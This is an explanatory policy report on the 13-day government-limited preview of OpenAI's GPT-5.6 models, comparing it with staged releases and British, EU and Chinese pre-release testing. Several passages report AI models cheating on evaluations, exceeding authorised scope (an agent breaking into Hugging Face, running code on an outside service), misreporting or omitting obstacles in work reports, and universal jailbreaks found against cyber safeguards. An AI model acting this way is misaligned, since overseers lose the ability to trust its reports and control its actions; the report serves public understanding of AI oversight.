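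Some outsiders had been using GPT-5.6 long before these events. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Pietro Schirano, who runs the design company MagicPath AI, said he had been testing it for months. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote that "we lost access to 5.6", but he did not explain when or why in the post Axios quoted. If the government's limit was the cause, it cut off testers OpenAI had chosen, who had already had plenty of time to misuse the model.

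### Why Terra and Luna waited too

The limit covered all three models, although the government's stated worry was about the strongest. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, meaning it was about as good at hacking as the Anthropic model that had alarmed US officials in April. It is not plausible that Luna was that capable, though Sol might have been.

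OpenAI tested Sol, Terra and Luna on 63 hacking challenges that an earlier model had mostly failed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), Sol solved 96.7 percent. Terra did better than GPT-5.5. Luna did better than GPT-5.4 but worse than GPT-5.5, which was already available to the public.

OpenAI rated all three models as High, the level below Critical, for cyber risk and for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the High cyber level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. But OpenAI had given GPT-5.5 the same cyber rating and released it, so the rating does not explain why Luna's release was delayed.

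There are better arguments for caution about the cheaper models. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets cares about price, and Luna's output cost a fifth as much as Sol's. Luna also lacked the activation classifiers that OpenAI gave Sol and Terra. These classifiers monitor a model's internal signals while it writes and pause the answer if it seems to be heading towards something harmful. For Luna, OpenAI relied on the other filters, which scan the conversation itself.

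Neither OpenAI nor the administration has made these arguments publicly. The most likely explanation is that officials were treating GPT-5.6 as one product, and nobody had a strong reason to negotiate separate terms for its cheapest version. OpenAI had itself treated the family as a unit when it tested Sol for Critical cyber ability, found that it fell short, and inferred that the two smaller models must too.

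### Why OpenAI placed Sol below Critical

OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a goal.

The main evidence came from a test called VulnLMP. OpenAI gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-protected programs, including web browsers, and enough computing power to follow many leads at once for days. A crash counted only as a lead, and to get more credit Sol had to produce evidence that separate software could confirm.

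Sol found real memory flaws. In some cases it also built primitives, which give partial control over a program, such as the ability to read or change memory that should be off limits. Attackers chain primitives into a full exploit. With one flaw, GPT-5.5 had managed only to crash the program, while Sol gained some control over it. But Sol never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI thought Sol searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work.

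That is good evidence that Sol was below Critical, but OpenAI qualified it in two ways. The announcement limited the finding to "the conditions tested", and a patient criminal group might use better tools than OpenAI did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the broad release, said Sol could not produce critical exploits in software in its "standard configurations", but some organisations turn off the default protections.

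Outside testers mostly agreed that Sol fell short against hard targets but disagreed on how much it had improved. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, gave Sol 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current commercial products. Sol solved 19 of them, while GPT-5.5 had solved 11 of 205. Sol failed all nine of the hardest challenges it attempted, and Irregular rated it about as strong as GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger.

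UK AISI found a bigger improvement, with Sol averaging 95 percent on the institute's expert tasks, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.5. Sol also finished The Last Ones, the institute's simulated corporate network, in 7 of 10 attempts. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into exploits, OpenAI reported scores of 73.5 percent for Sol and 74.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

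These results are compatible because the testers measured different skills. Irregular tested whether Sol could find previously unknown flaws, and it was only slightly better at that than a model already on sale. The institute mainly tested whether a model could sustain a long attack once inside a network. The administration's phrase "Mythos-like" is therefore fair for some kinds of attack, though OpenAI could fairly have objected that the gain in finding new flaws was small.

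Even that small gain had practical consequences. Irregular reported that the flaws Sol found included one that let users with read-only access change or delete data in a widely used database system, and another that let a malicious phone app read other apps' private data. Criminals would pay for these flaws, although finding them did not make Sol a Critical model.

### The other results

The government's public case was based on hacking, but the biology results also deserved attention. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Sol with OpenAI's content filters off, including a version with its built-in restrictions removed. Sol got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on several expert-level tests, including 68.3 percent on World-Class Bio, where GPT-5.5 had scored 59.7. SecureBio concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, such as laboratory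 experts with little computing experience, though it found weaknesses in the model's judgement.

Sol scored below the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's own tests for the Critical biological level, and far below on two of them. For example, it correctly picked out proteins that would bind to a target 7.6 percent of the time, against a threshold of 30 percent.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked for during coding work, though it did so rarely. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by themselves, could not get a reliable figure for Sol because the model cheated so often. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. UK AISI saw attempted cheating in 12 percent of its cyber samples,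 slightly less than with GPT-5.5. In one case, when given an impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

The most worrying results concerned the safeguards. Over several rounds, UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some let Sol work through long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, with little apparent loss of ability. By 9 July OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported. OpenAI released the model although the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

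This was a harder test of the safeguards than a real attack would be, because OpenAI let the institute read the monitoring model's reasoning, see the exact wording of the policy, and watch in real time which messages the filters flagged. An outsider would have to guess at all of that, so "within hours" probably understates the effort a real attacker would need. Still, OpenAI's automated search had made the safeguards look much stronger. Its best universal jailbreak succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes. The institute's staff evidently found approaches that the automated search had missed.

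Starting on 3 June, four private organisations also tested the safeguards by attacking them for more than a month. OpenAI wrote that it had dealt with all their findings before launch.

The GPT-5.6 system card has no section on CAISI's tests, although the GPT-5.5 card had two, one on biology and one on cyber. CAISI's testing was apparently the basis for the clearance, yet the only published government findings on GPT-5.6 are British. CAISI may have considered its results too sensitive to publish, or it may have finished too late for the card. Neither CAISI nor OpenAI has explained the omission.

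### What were the "many changes"?

On the day of the broad release, Altman told CNBC (2026) that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the process. He said that when government testers found something, OpenAI would either agree that it was a problem and propose a fix, or argue that the behaviour was good. He did not describe any of the changes, and neither OpenAI nor the administration has since published a list of them.

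OpenAI published one system card at the start of the preview, in June, and another at the end, in July. The July card says that OpenAI was taking "a more conservative approach" and that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. It also describes an option in ChatGPT and Codex to retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The June card mentions neither the tenfold increase nor the retry option.

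It is plausible that officials demanded stricter filters, particularly since Anthropic had just got Fable 5 back after adding a stricter classifier. But OpenAI compared Sol with earlier models, not with the version its first customers had, so the stricter safeguards may already have been in place on 26 June. OpenAI's announcement that day warned customers that the safeguards might block some legitimate work.

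OpenAI's published test of its monitoring system does not settle whether the filter became far stricter. The system caught 81.6 percent of high-risk cyber material overall in June and 80.6 percent in July. For users' prompts alone, the figure rose from 71.6 to 74.9 percent. A filter that had become far stricter during those two weeks should have caught noticeably more, unless OpenAI made the change in another part of the system or altered the test.

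The July card also describes two measures missing from the June card's account of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for giving vetted security workers a version with fewer restrictions. Individual members must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the models most capable of hacking, and OpenAI was taking further steps to restrict access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. Both measures could address government worries about foreign spies using stolen or fraudulent accounts, so they are probably the best candidates for changes that officials wanted. This is only a guess from the timing, and OpenAI may have planned both anyway.

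Altman was also talking about the whole process, which started in May, so the June card could already include some of the changes, though nobody outside could recognise them.

### OpenAI's reasons and the government's

OpenAI said in its announcement that it agreed to the limited preview because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", while it helped the administration develop the framework that Trump's order required. In other words, OpenAI wanted to sell GPT-5.6 to everyone in July and thought accepting a short delay was safer than arguing, which was sensible after what had happened to Anthropic.

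In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The argument about defenders is the most serious, because OpenAI thought Sol's edge in defence over attack might shrink as models improved. If so, each week of delay left defenders less time to use that edge.

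OpenAI's objection is a reason to give defenders the model early, but it does not require giving the model to everyone at once. A preview for several hundred hospitals, utilities and software suppliers would have addressed it fairly well. The objection applies most strongly to a list as short as 20, whose members the public cannot check.

OpenAI objected more to the government's control over the customers and the timetable than to a gradual launch. It justified "a phased release" by citing Sol's improved abilities and acknowledging that no test could cover every way of using the model. The timetable also mattered commercially, because a broad release on 26 June would have given OpenAI several days without competition from Fable 5, its main rival's best public model, which was offline until 1 July.

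The administration explained itself mostly through unnamed sources, who told Axios that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards first because the models were so powerful. They denied that the government was suddenly tightening its control. The two White House offices wanted the limit in place while the government built its framework for testing new models. Fortune (2026) described the aim as keeping advanced hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states.

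UK AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in every round and expected to find more. These results support the worry about safeguards, but they also make the clearance harder to understand. If the safeguards were the reason to wait, officials must have decided that the safeguards had become good enough, but they have not disclosed what standard they used.

By 9 July Altman sounded much happier. He told CNBC that the process had been productive, that the government's technical ability was impressive, and that he supported government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair, quick". He expected the next review to go more smoothly. His praise is weak evidence that the tests were good, since he would need the same officials' goodwill for his next model. The administration reviewed GPT-6 Astra later that summer. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*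 (2026), Altman stressed that this review was voluntary but said OpenAI "of course did it".

### What the 13 days were for

The 13-day delay seems to have been mainly for testing. OpenAI told Axios at the start that the government supported a broad launch soon, unless additional testing raised concerns. CAISI then ran tests, OpenAI's experts answered questions in Washington, and the clearance followed. The delay was also close to the "couple of weeks" that Altman had predicted in his memo, so officials do not appear to have found anything that changed the schedule much.

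Agencies probably spent some of the time reaching agreement with one another. Lutnick had asked for wider sign-off two days before the limited launch, and the government had not finished a procedure for giving it. This part of the delay could have affected even a company with a good model and good safeguards.

There is much less evidence that the delay gave defenders a head start, which was the June order's purpose for giving trusted partners early access. Nobody has published an example of a flaw that one of the 20 companies found and fixed during the preview. OpenAI instead described the customers' role as helping it learn whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. That is useful product testing, but a company could do it without government involvement.

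Whether the 13-day delay made the public safer depends on what CAISI found and what OpenAI did about it. The delay was justified if CAISI discovered a serious weakness that the British institute and the private testers had missed, and OpenAI fixed it. If CAISI only confirmed what others had already reported, the same result might have been possible without making ordinary customers wait.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, but outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI did too. If it did, the administration cleared the model knowing that more were likely to exist. If it found none, its testing may have been weaker than UK AISI's, or it may have had less access to OpenAI's safeguards.

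## How does a government preview compare with staged release by the company?

OpenAI had been holding back models by its own choice for seven years before the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6. In a staged release, the developer sets the steps and can change them without asking anyone. The first well-known case was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

### GPT-2 in 2019

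GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, often fluently enough to pass for human writing. OpenAI initially withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. The company released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

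OpenAI used the time between stages for research, some of it by outside groups that had early access to the larger versions. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's writing at 6.91 out of 10 for the full model and 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that further training could make GPT-2 write extremist propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

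The original fear now looks exaggerated, and some researchers thought so at the time. But the lack of misuse is weak evidence that the caution was pointless, because the strongest version was unavailable for most of those nine months.

Withholding the full-size model protected the public only until somebody else built a copy, which OpenAI could not control. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published one they had made with about $50,000 of cloud computing. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* recalls that OpenAI "famously didn't release" an early model in 2019, but doesn't mention that the company published the full model before the year ended.

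OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size because it was publishing the weights and could not take back a version that people had downloaded. In 2026 the leading American developers mostly kept their weights private and let customers use the models on company servers. They could therefore stage a release by customer or task and withdraw access later.

### Thresholds inside the company

Developers' safety policies tie release decisions to capability thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and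 a board committee oversees the decisions.

The obvious weakness is that everyone in that chain works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The advantage is that the policy applies long before a finished model is ready to preview. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. A government test just before release would have come too late to prevent that. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to everyday use by employees, and another before the model reached customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

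### Vetted access: Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic started Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing security flaws, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By early June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

Glasswing is the best-known example of a company restricting its own model, but Anthropic ran it in collaboration with US officials, who approved a list of partners. Unlike with GPT-5.6, the company had already decided on a limited release before officials looked at the list.

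OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which it divided into two tiers on 10 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, members of Daybreak Blue can use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen ordinary customers' security requests, for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware, though the model itself still refuses some requests. Members of Daybreak Red also get models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work.

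OpenAI tested the versions on a set of sensitive requests, such as combining several flaws into a working attack. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5 percent of them, Sol with Blue access completed 2 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, one of the Red models, completed 95 percent. Blue members therefore get little more help with offensive work than the general public does, and OpenAI needs to vet Red members much more carefully than Blue ones.

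Governments are also customers in staged releases. OpenAI has given its cyber models to NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Unlike the officials reviewing GPT-5.6, these agencies get access only if OpenAI chooses to give it.

### Weaker public versions

A company can also release a model to everyone at once but restrict some of its capabilities. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.2, the public version, which blocks tasks such as writing exploits and most biology research. Organisations that want Claude Mythos 5.2, a version with looser safeguards, must apply through a verification programme for either cyber or life sciences work, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

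Business customers outside the cyber programme can get partial access to Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks the repairs. They get much of the model's skill at finding bugs, but presumably much less freedom to use it against someone else's network.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version of the model could review and patch code but refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are small attacks that prove a flaw is real. This inconveniences honest researchers, who often need such an exploit to persuade a vendor to act. OpenAI refused a wider range of requests from accounts it considered higher risk.

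OpenAI placed even stricter limits on GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged that the new limits blocked some legitimate research and that the model was less useful than its predecessor even for security tasks OpenAI allowed.

### Delay and cancellation

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing when it found the model might be Critical, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 3 September it gave Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and promised it to paying customers "over the coming days".

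Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the release was phased to let businesses deal with their vulnerabilities first. A head start of a few days gives a company very little time to find a flaw, confirm it, write a patch and install it without breaking anything. The weaker public version probably protected people more than the head start did, since it stayed in place afterward.

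In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told journalists that the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users. ITPro cited reports that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions.

OpenAI did sell the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* kept the same prices for its successor. In June, by contrast, the government's limit kept all three GPT-5.6 models from the public, including the cheapest. A developer knows its models well enough to hold back only one in a family, and it has a commercial reason to release the others.

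### Six releases compared

| Model | Who chose the limit | Who had first access | How long it lasted | What ended it | Government test before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, with US officials approving a list of partners | About 50 Glasswing organisations | About two months, from April | Mythos 5 replaced it on 9 June | UK AISI tested it, but it is unclear whether partners already had access |
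| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, for the security version only | Ordinary customers; vetted users for GPT-5.5-Cyber | Security version still restricted in August | Not disclosed | CAISI and UK AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Daybreak organisations, from 3 September | Days, according to OpenAI's plan | Wider rollout to paying customers | US officials reviewed it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No customers | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November | Not disclosed |
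| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Selected partners | Not disclosed | Broad release on 9 November | UK AISI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, for security work only | Paying customers; approved Daybreak Red members for fewer refusals | No limited preview reported; security limits in force at launch | Not disclosed | UK AISI |

The evidence for the entry on early partner access to Fable 5.2 is thin. Its source, *Anthropic шокираше* on the Macedonian news site Denar.mk, says only that the preview had been going on for some time.

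### Have government previews become routine since GPT-5.6?

Government testing before release looks close to routine, at least in Britain. UK AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its launch. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi noted that the system card dated 17 November included UK AISI's cyber results, so it had also done some work on GPT-6.2 Astra by launch day.

The role of American agencies is less clear. The administration reviewed GPT-6 Astra, but neither Help Net Security nor thezvi mentions an American agency among the testers of the November models. Both were summarising long documents, so the omission is weak evidence that no American test took place. Anthropic had promised in June to give officials wider early access, so it probably at least offered CAISI the later model.

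Government control over which customers get a model does not appear to have become routine. OpenAI chose to give Astra to a small group first. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6.2 models reached ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on the same day. There is no sign in either case that officials asked for a customer limit like the one on GPT-5.6.

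Officials may still have been choosing customers for the less restricted versions. The emails about cleared partners that the government withheld from Protect Democracy run until 17 September, two weeks after Astra's launch. They could concern Glasswing, which Anthropic was still expanding in coordination with the government on 30 June, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. By November organisations were applying for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's own programmes, and it is unclear whether officials had any part in deciding which ones got access.

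The 13-day limit on GPT-5.6 looks more like an exception than the start of a standard procedure. The evidence covers two companies over five months and does not include Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### What each side knows

Government testers can use classified information about attackers and compare models from several companies. A developer knows how it trained the model and how the safeguards work, and after launch the developer can see what millions of people try to do with it.

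In early testing across its own products, Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks did no good. A company can hardly discover such blocks without many ordinary users doing ordinary work. A staged release to twenty trusted partners would reveal some of them, but a government preview in which testers try to break the model would reveal almost none.

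### Incentives

A developer loses money while it waits, particularly if a rival is about to launch. Bloomberg (2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These facts show how much depends on a launch date, though they don't show that OpenAI rushed.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company will sometimes accept the loss from withholding a model. However, Astra misreported its own work, which customers would have noticed and which made it a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial and safety interests mostly aligned. OpenAI would have less commercial reason to withhold a model that satisfied its customers but helped a few of them hack other people, because the victims don't pay OpenAI.

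GPT-6.2 Astra shows how hard it is to check a company's release decisions. In early tests it resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests and then released it. The model was also more likely to omit obstacles it had encountered when reporting on its work, which seems related to the problem that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. OpenAI may have had good reasons for releasing one model and not the other, and an outsider who had tested both could have confirmed whether it did.

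Officials are biased toward delay, since voters will blame them for a disaster but will rarely notice that a useful model arrived late. They also have their own interests; the NSA, for example, wants to use the models. A government preview corrects for a company's commercial motive, but it adds motives that are harder for the public to see.

### What a company can take back

A developer that hosts its model can tighten a filter, close an account or switch the model off. Anthropic, for example, took Fable 5 offline within hours of Lutnick's letter. This control makes staged release a reasonable way to learn, because the developer can stop when a mistake has affected 50 customers rather than everyone.

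Withdrawing access to a model can only stop future use. If a customer has already used the model to write an exploit or a recipe for a pathogen, the exploit or recipe still works after the company closes the account. The ability to withdraw access is therefore a good argument for staged release when the likely harms build up over many uses, but a poor one when a single answer could do great damage.

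For a danger that one answer could unleash, a preview before launch may be the only useful time for officials to object.

### What delay costs users and defenders

A short delay mostly annoys people. Within hours of GPT-6 Astra's launch, Altman apologised for its "messy rollout" to paying ChatGPT subscribers who could not yet use the model, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

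A stronger complaint about limited release is that it helps too few defenders. Chris Boehm, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, said that when only 200 organisations have a capability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry." He was welcoming the public release of Fable 5, which would let everyone examine their own code.

He is right about flaws specific to one organisation, such as a badly configured server, because nobody else will fix those, but he is less right about shared software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has worked with successive Claude models all year, and one of its engineers told Anthropic that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Every Firefox user benefits from those repairs without needing access to Mythos. In Poland, the national cyber response team used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software, and the manufacturer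 released fixes that anyone with one of the routers could install.

A small group can therefore do a lot of good if most of its members are organisations that write or check widely used software. A group of 20 large companies that each use the model on their own systems would help far fewer people. The public does not know which kind of group was chosen for GPT-5.6.

Permanent restrictions may harm defenders more than a two-week delay. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, responders could not use frontier models because of the models' safeguards. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said Daybreak Blue fixes this problem. It does so for organisations that have already joined, but a hospital that first hears of Daybreak during an attack still has to apply.

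Some organisations may not be ready for access. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reported that Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's work with governments, defended a "crawl, walk, run" approach. That seems fair for a utility with no one to install patches, though Carlson works for the company that decides who gets access.

### Why the two can work together

A government preview and a staged release solve different problems, and a developer can use both for the same model. Officials can test a version without safeguards while the company prepares its launch. If they find that the model is dangerous mainly because it can help with cyberattacks, the company can release a public version that refuses such requests and give vetted defenders the full version. The company can then loosen or tighten the limits as it learns from how people use the model.

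The release of Fable 5.2 came close to this. UK AISI and two private organisations first tested the underlying model. Anthropic then sold a restricted version to everyone and a less restricted one to customers it had vetted. This process did not require officials to approve the customers.

The main drawback of combining a government preview with staged release is delay, since the June order puts the government's access before the partners'. Giving both groups access at once would shorten the wait, and makes sense for a model no better at hacking than those already on sale, like GPT-5.6 Luna. For a model that might be Critical, it is worth waiting to hear from the government's testers before anyone else gets access, since a partner's employee could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

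### Why published weights defeat later stages

All of the later stages depend on customers having to use the developer's servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model privately, so no further stages of release are possible. The filters on the company's servers don't apply to these private copies, and users can train away the refusals built into the model. The developer also can't cut off a user by closing an account.

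A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can first publish smaller models, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or host the full model for some months and watch how people use it. Hosting gives incomplete evidence because customers may not be able to retrain the model freely. The Middlebury researchers found the propaganda problem in GPT-2 by retraining it, so anyone testing a model before its weights go public should retrain it too.

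A government preview is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because a company cannot withdraw an open model if it finds a problem after release. However, the unpublished American framework reportedly leaves out open models.

If a rival publishes the weights of a model that is equally good at hacking, limiting Mythos 5.2 to vetted customers does little to keep that ability from attackers. Defenders then have only the time between the first closed model with an ability and the first open one to prepare, and neither the company nor the government that arranged the delay can decide how long that is.

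## What do Britain, the European Union and China require before release?

Britain requires nothing before release, and UK AISI tests unreleased models only when developers agree. EU law requires developers to assess and reduce the dangers of their most capable models, but they can launch without waiting for official approval. China comes closest to requiring a licence. A company there must complete a security assessment and a filing before offering a generative AI service to the public, and the assessment largely covers what the model will say.

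### Britain: testing by agreement

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the British government. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said officials were doing this work themselves partly because companies' own safety research had no common standard of quality. It also said that only governments could test for national security dangers, because those tests need very sensitive knowledge.

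The institute can't require developers to provide a model or delay its release. According to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told The Times in February 2025 that he would make the voluntary testing agreements mandatory and was confident that Trump would not object. That October a member of Parliament asked what compulsory testing would do for public safety. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the institute worked "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. Access was still voluntary in September 2026.

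What a developer shares therefore depends on its agreement with AISI. The institute signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and started a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI even let the institute read its monitoring model's reasoning. No rule sets how long before launch testers must receive a model.

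*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, called the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, and it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It gives away its testing software and runs a £27 million fund with outside partners for research on keeping AI systems under control.

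UK AISI publishes a lot for a security body. Some results appear on its website and others in the developer's system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, for example, has a section on the institute's tests of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends). But the institute chooses what to release. It explained in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that many results contain sensitive material, and that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

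It is harder to find out which models the institute has not seen. Google DeepMind had given it early access to Gemini 3, and in January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026) replied, in a second answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing. A parliamentary committee has also had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had left his committee's July request unconfirmed until September, when it offered a date on which members would be away.

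### The American request of September 2026

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Because the account comes from officials of both governments, the request itself is well established.

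It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". None of the reports mentions a legal order. Both companies were likely to comply without one, because the export controls on Fable 5 had come only three months earlier.

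Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It had also written that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story. This suggests the US government had some say over who could use the model abroad, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic refused the institute because of the request. Anthropic declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but the other reports name only Mythos 5.1, so he may have counted one refusal twice.

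There is no evidence that OpenAI withheld anything. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that month that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Altman said that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had requested no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Nobody has published whether the American review came before the British test, but if it did, OpenAI did what the White House wanted and the British still got their test.

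The law Kyle had proposed might not have helped with Mythos 5.1. A country can make testing a condition of selling a model to its citizens, but Anthropic was not offering that model to British customers.

The policy lasted less than three weeks after it became public. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, by then the minister for AI, announced that Britain would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. The White House had not answered Reuters' request for comment, so the public evidence for the reversal comes mostly from British sources.

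The terms are also unclear. Politico reported that the British had to wait for the American review, while the Telegraph reported that the companies were not to share models before release at all. The effect is the same if the American review lasts until release. If it ends earlier, Washington could drop the ban that the Telegraph described and still insist on reviewing models first.

In practice, UK AISI regained pre-release access to both companies' models. It tested the model behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 before that model's release on 9 November. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Diario TI gives no source for the testing dates, but they fit the British results that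 thezvi found in the launch-day system card.

The public had to wait until 1 December, when the institute published its full results and the National Cyber Security Centre issued advice alongside them. The Centre told British organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours rather than days. British officials had good reason to give that advice by 13 November. OpenAI's limits on the public version made the delay less dangerous, but a preview meant to help defenders should get advice to them before launch if possible.

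### The European Union: duties in law, details in a code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn about a model while it is still in training.

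Article 55 of the Act sets the main duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Article 53 requires technical documentation, which the Commission can ask to see. These duties also apply to American companies that sell in the EU.

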